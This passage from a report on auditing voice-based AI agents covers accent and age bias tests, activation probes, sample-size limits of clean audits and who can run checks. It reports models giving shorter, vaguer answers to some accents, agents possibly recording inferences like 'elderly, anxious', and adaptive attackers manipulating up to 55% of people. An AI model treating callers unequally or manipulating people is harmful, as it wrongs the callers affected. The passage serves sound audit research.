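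Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, did this with speech. They cloned a male and a female voice for each of six accents and had every voice ask the same 40 questions with and without hesitations. Three models answered, producing 2,880 exchanges. The models identified the accent correctly 19% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing, and nearly always said "American". Yet 18 people who compared the written answers, without knowing who had asked, ranked those given to the Eastern European and Chinese voices significantly below those given to the American ones. Low-rated answers were just as polite as the others, but shorter and vaguer.

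A model can treat speakers differently by accent even when it can't identify the accent. The models that refused to name attributes in HearSay may also have acted on what they heard.

Two voices per accent are too few to be sure that the accent was responsible, because each voice has other peculiarities and cloning may add more. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) warns that current ways of altering a voice inevitably change more than the intended trait. Mishearing is another possible cause. The model with the widest gap in helpfulness between accents also made far more errors transcribing Eastern European speech than British speech. The caller gets a worse answer either way, but the operator would need to fix a different part of the system if mishearing were the cause.

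Recordings of real people avoid the cloning problem. In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 91 actors who all spoke the same 12 sentences, and of 406 people with six different first languages who all read the same paragraph. They gave the recordings to 12 models with open-ended tasks, such as suggesting hobbies or assessing a job candidate. Their score runs from 0 to 100. When two groups are compared, it is roughly the percentage of answers that would have to change for both groups to receive the same mix. To test whether a score could be due to chance, they shuffled the group labels between speakers instead of between recordings, because clips from the same speaker are not independent.

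Every model showed significant differences on at least four of the ten combinations of task and trait. One model scored 46 for gender on hobbies, steering women towards cooking and yoga, and men towards hiking and martial arts. A score of 46 means that more than half of the answers were still in common, so Lin and colleagues overstate the difference when they describe such distributions as barely overlapping. Across the models, the average gender score was 14 for hobbies and 2 for assessing candidates, so results on one task are a poor guide to another. Refusal rates hardly differed between groups, so an audit that counted only refusals would have missed these differences.

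The test format matters too. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports more bias when a model compares two versions of a message than when it rates each one alone. Separate ratings are closer to the work of a booking agent, which deals with one caller at a time, while comparisons are closer to the work of software that ranks callers, like Budapest Bank's.

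To test the dental practice's agent, an auditor could play the mother's request in the voices of a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old and compare the appointments offered. The auditor should also compare what the agent looks up and what it writes in the patient's record, since it might give both callers the same slot and still write "elderly, anxious" about one of them.

### Looking inside the model

Matched pairs cannot reveal an inference that changes nothing the auditor can see. Researchers have tried to find such inferences with probes. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as the user's gender, from those numbers. The simplest kind computes

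p = σ(x · θ)

where x is the list of activations, θ is a list of weights that the probe learns, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, applied this to the chatbot LLaMa2Chat-13B. They had language models write 13,900 conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. On conversations held back from training, their best probes identified the attribute 94% to 98% of the time. When they shifted the activations in the direction associated with a particular kind of user, the chatbot's answers changed. Asked about travel to Hawaii, it had offered direct and connecting flights, but with the user set to low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. Chen and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had an internal "user model",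 and built a dashboard that let people see and change it.

In October 2026, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked how much of this the words alone could explain. A simple classifier that saw only short runs of text from the conversations, and nothing from inside the chatbot, scored 92% to 98%. The conversations had been role-played to reveal the attribute, so the high probe scores neither establish nor rule out an internal picture of the user. Garg recommends measuring a probe's score R against a floor F, which is what simple features of the input can predict, and a ceiling C, which is the best that the full input allows:

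U = (R − F) / (C − F)

A probe that scores 96%, with a floor of 95% and a ceiling of 100%, is only a fifth of the way from floor to ceiling. A probe that scores 75%, with a floor of 50% and the same ceiling, is halfway, although its raw score is lower.

Garg's check does not affect the Hawaii result, which came from changing the activations. But the researchers chose how strongly to change them, and an ordinary conversation may not change them as much.

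Other recent work separates the presence of information from its use:

- *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemma model to identify users' demographic groups. The probes generally beat simple baselines in the later layers, but their F1 scores mostly stayed below 0.3.
- Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, had Mistral-7B predict how groups such as Asian Hindus answer opinion surveys. Inside the model, groups with similar real opinions tended to lie close together. Yet replacing the group named in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2% of their error.
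- *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that a small Llama model weakly encoded the gender of the name at the end of a message, which had no effect on its answers. Phrasing associated with women or men did change them.

A probe can detect information that the rest of the model never uses, because the auditor trains the probe to find any pattern that correlates with the attribute. A successful probe therefore shows only that the information is available. To show that the model uses it, an auditor has to change the information, either inside the model or with a matched pair, and see whether the output changes.

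A probe that finds nothing is also inconclusive. According to *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a probe's score depends partly on the sample size, on how many inputs contain demographic evidence, and on how the model arranges that evidence internally. With too few examples, a probe can miss a signal that is there, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model has none.

### The arithmetic of a clean audit

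Suppose an auditor picks 300 calls at random, examines everything the agent did in each, and finds no breach. If the true breach rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The audit therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1%. An operator that handles a million calls a month could still have up to about 10,000 breaches in that time. For larger samples with no breaches, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of sampled calls.

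| Clean calls | Highest rate not ruled out | Possible breaches in a million calls |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every breach. If the auditor notices only half, the limits double. The calculation also assumes the agent stays the same, so the auditor has to restart the count when the supplier changes the model.

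The limit also applies only to callers as a whole. If 2% of callers have a strong accent, a sample of 300 contains about six of them, and six clean calls rule out only rates above about 39% for that group. To get a tighter limit for these callers, an auditor has to deliberately include many more of them in the test.

Most random calls are also friendly. In the interview tests by Das and colleagues, the earlier attackers failed against all 20 people. By the same arithmetic, this rules out success rates above about 14% only for those attackers. The adaptive attackers succeeded against up to 55% of people.

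Sampling is unnecessary where software can check every call. At the skin clinic, a short program could compare each lookup with the table of permitted fields and flag any that fall outside it. No comparable check exists for inferences, which is a good reason to keep the voice away from the model.

### Who can run the checks

Data protection authorities have the widest access. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, they can audit a controller, demand information from it and obtain access to its equipment, which would include a phone agent's logs. But they have to know where to look, and Hungary's authority learned of Budapest Bank's analysis only while working on a different case.

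Outside researchers can measure the traffic of devices they buy and call a public phone line with matched voices. They can probe the activations of models whose weights anyone can download, but they would need the supplier's help to see those of a closed model. Apple publishes its server software for researchers to inspect and pays for important findings, though researchers can't expect as much from an ordinary cloud service.

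The operator that buys an agent is well placed to test it before it takes real calls. A dental practice, for example, could make test calls and refuse to sign a contract that denies it access to the tool-call logs. A small practice probably doesn't have the time or staff to make 3,000 calls, so its professional association or the supplier's larger customers would have to pay for a shared audit.

Callers are the least able to check whether an agent holds back. The mother can ask the practice for a copy of her data, and an honest reply would include any stored estimate of her age or mood. But she cannot repeat the call in someone else's voice to find out whether her own affected how the agent handled it.
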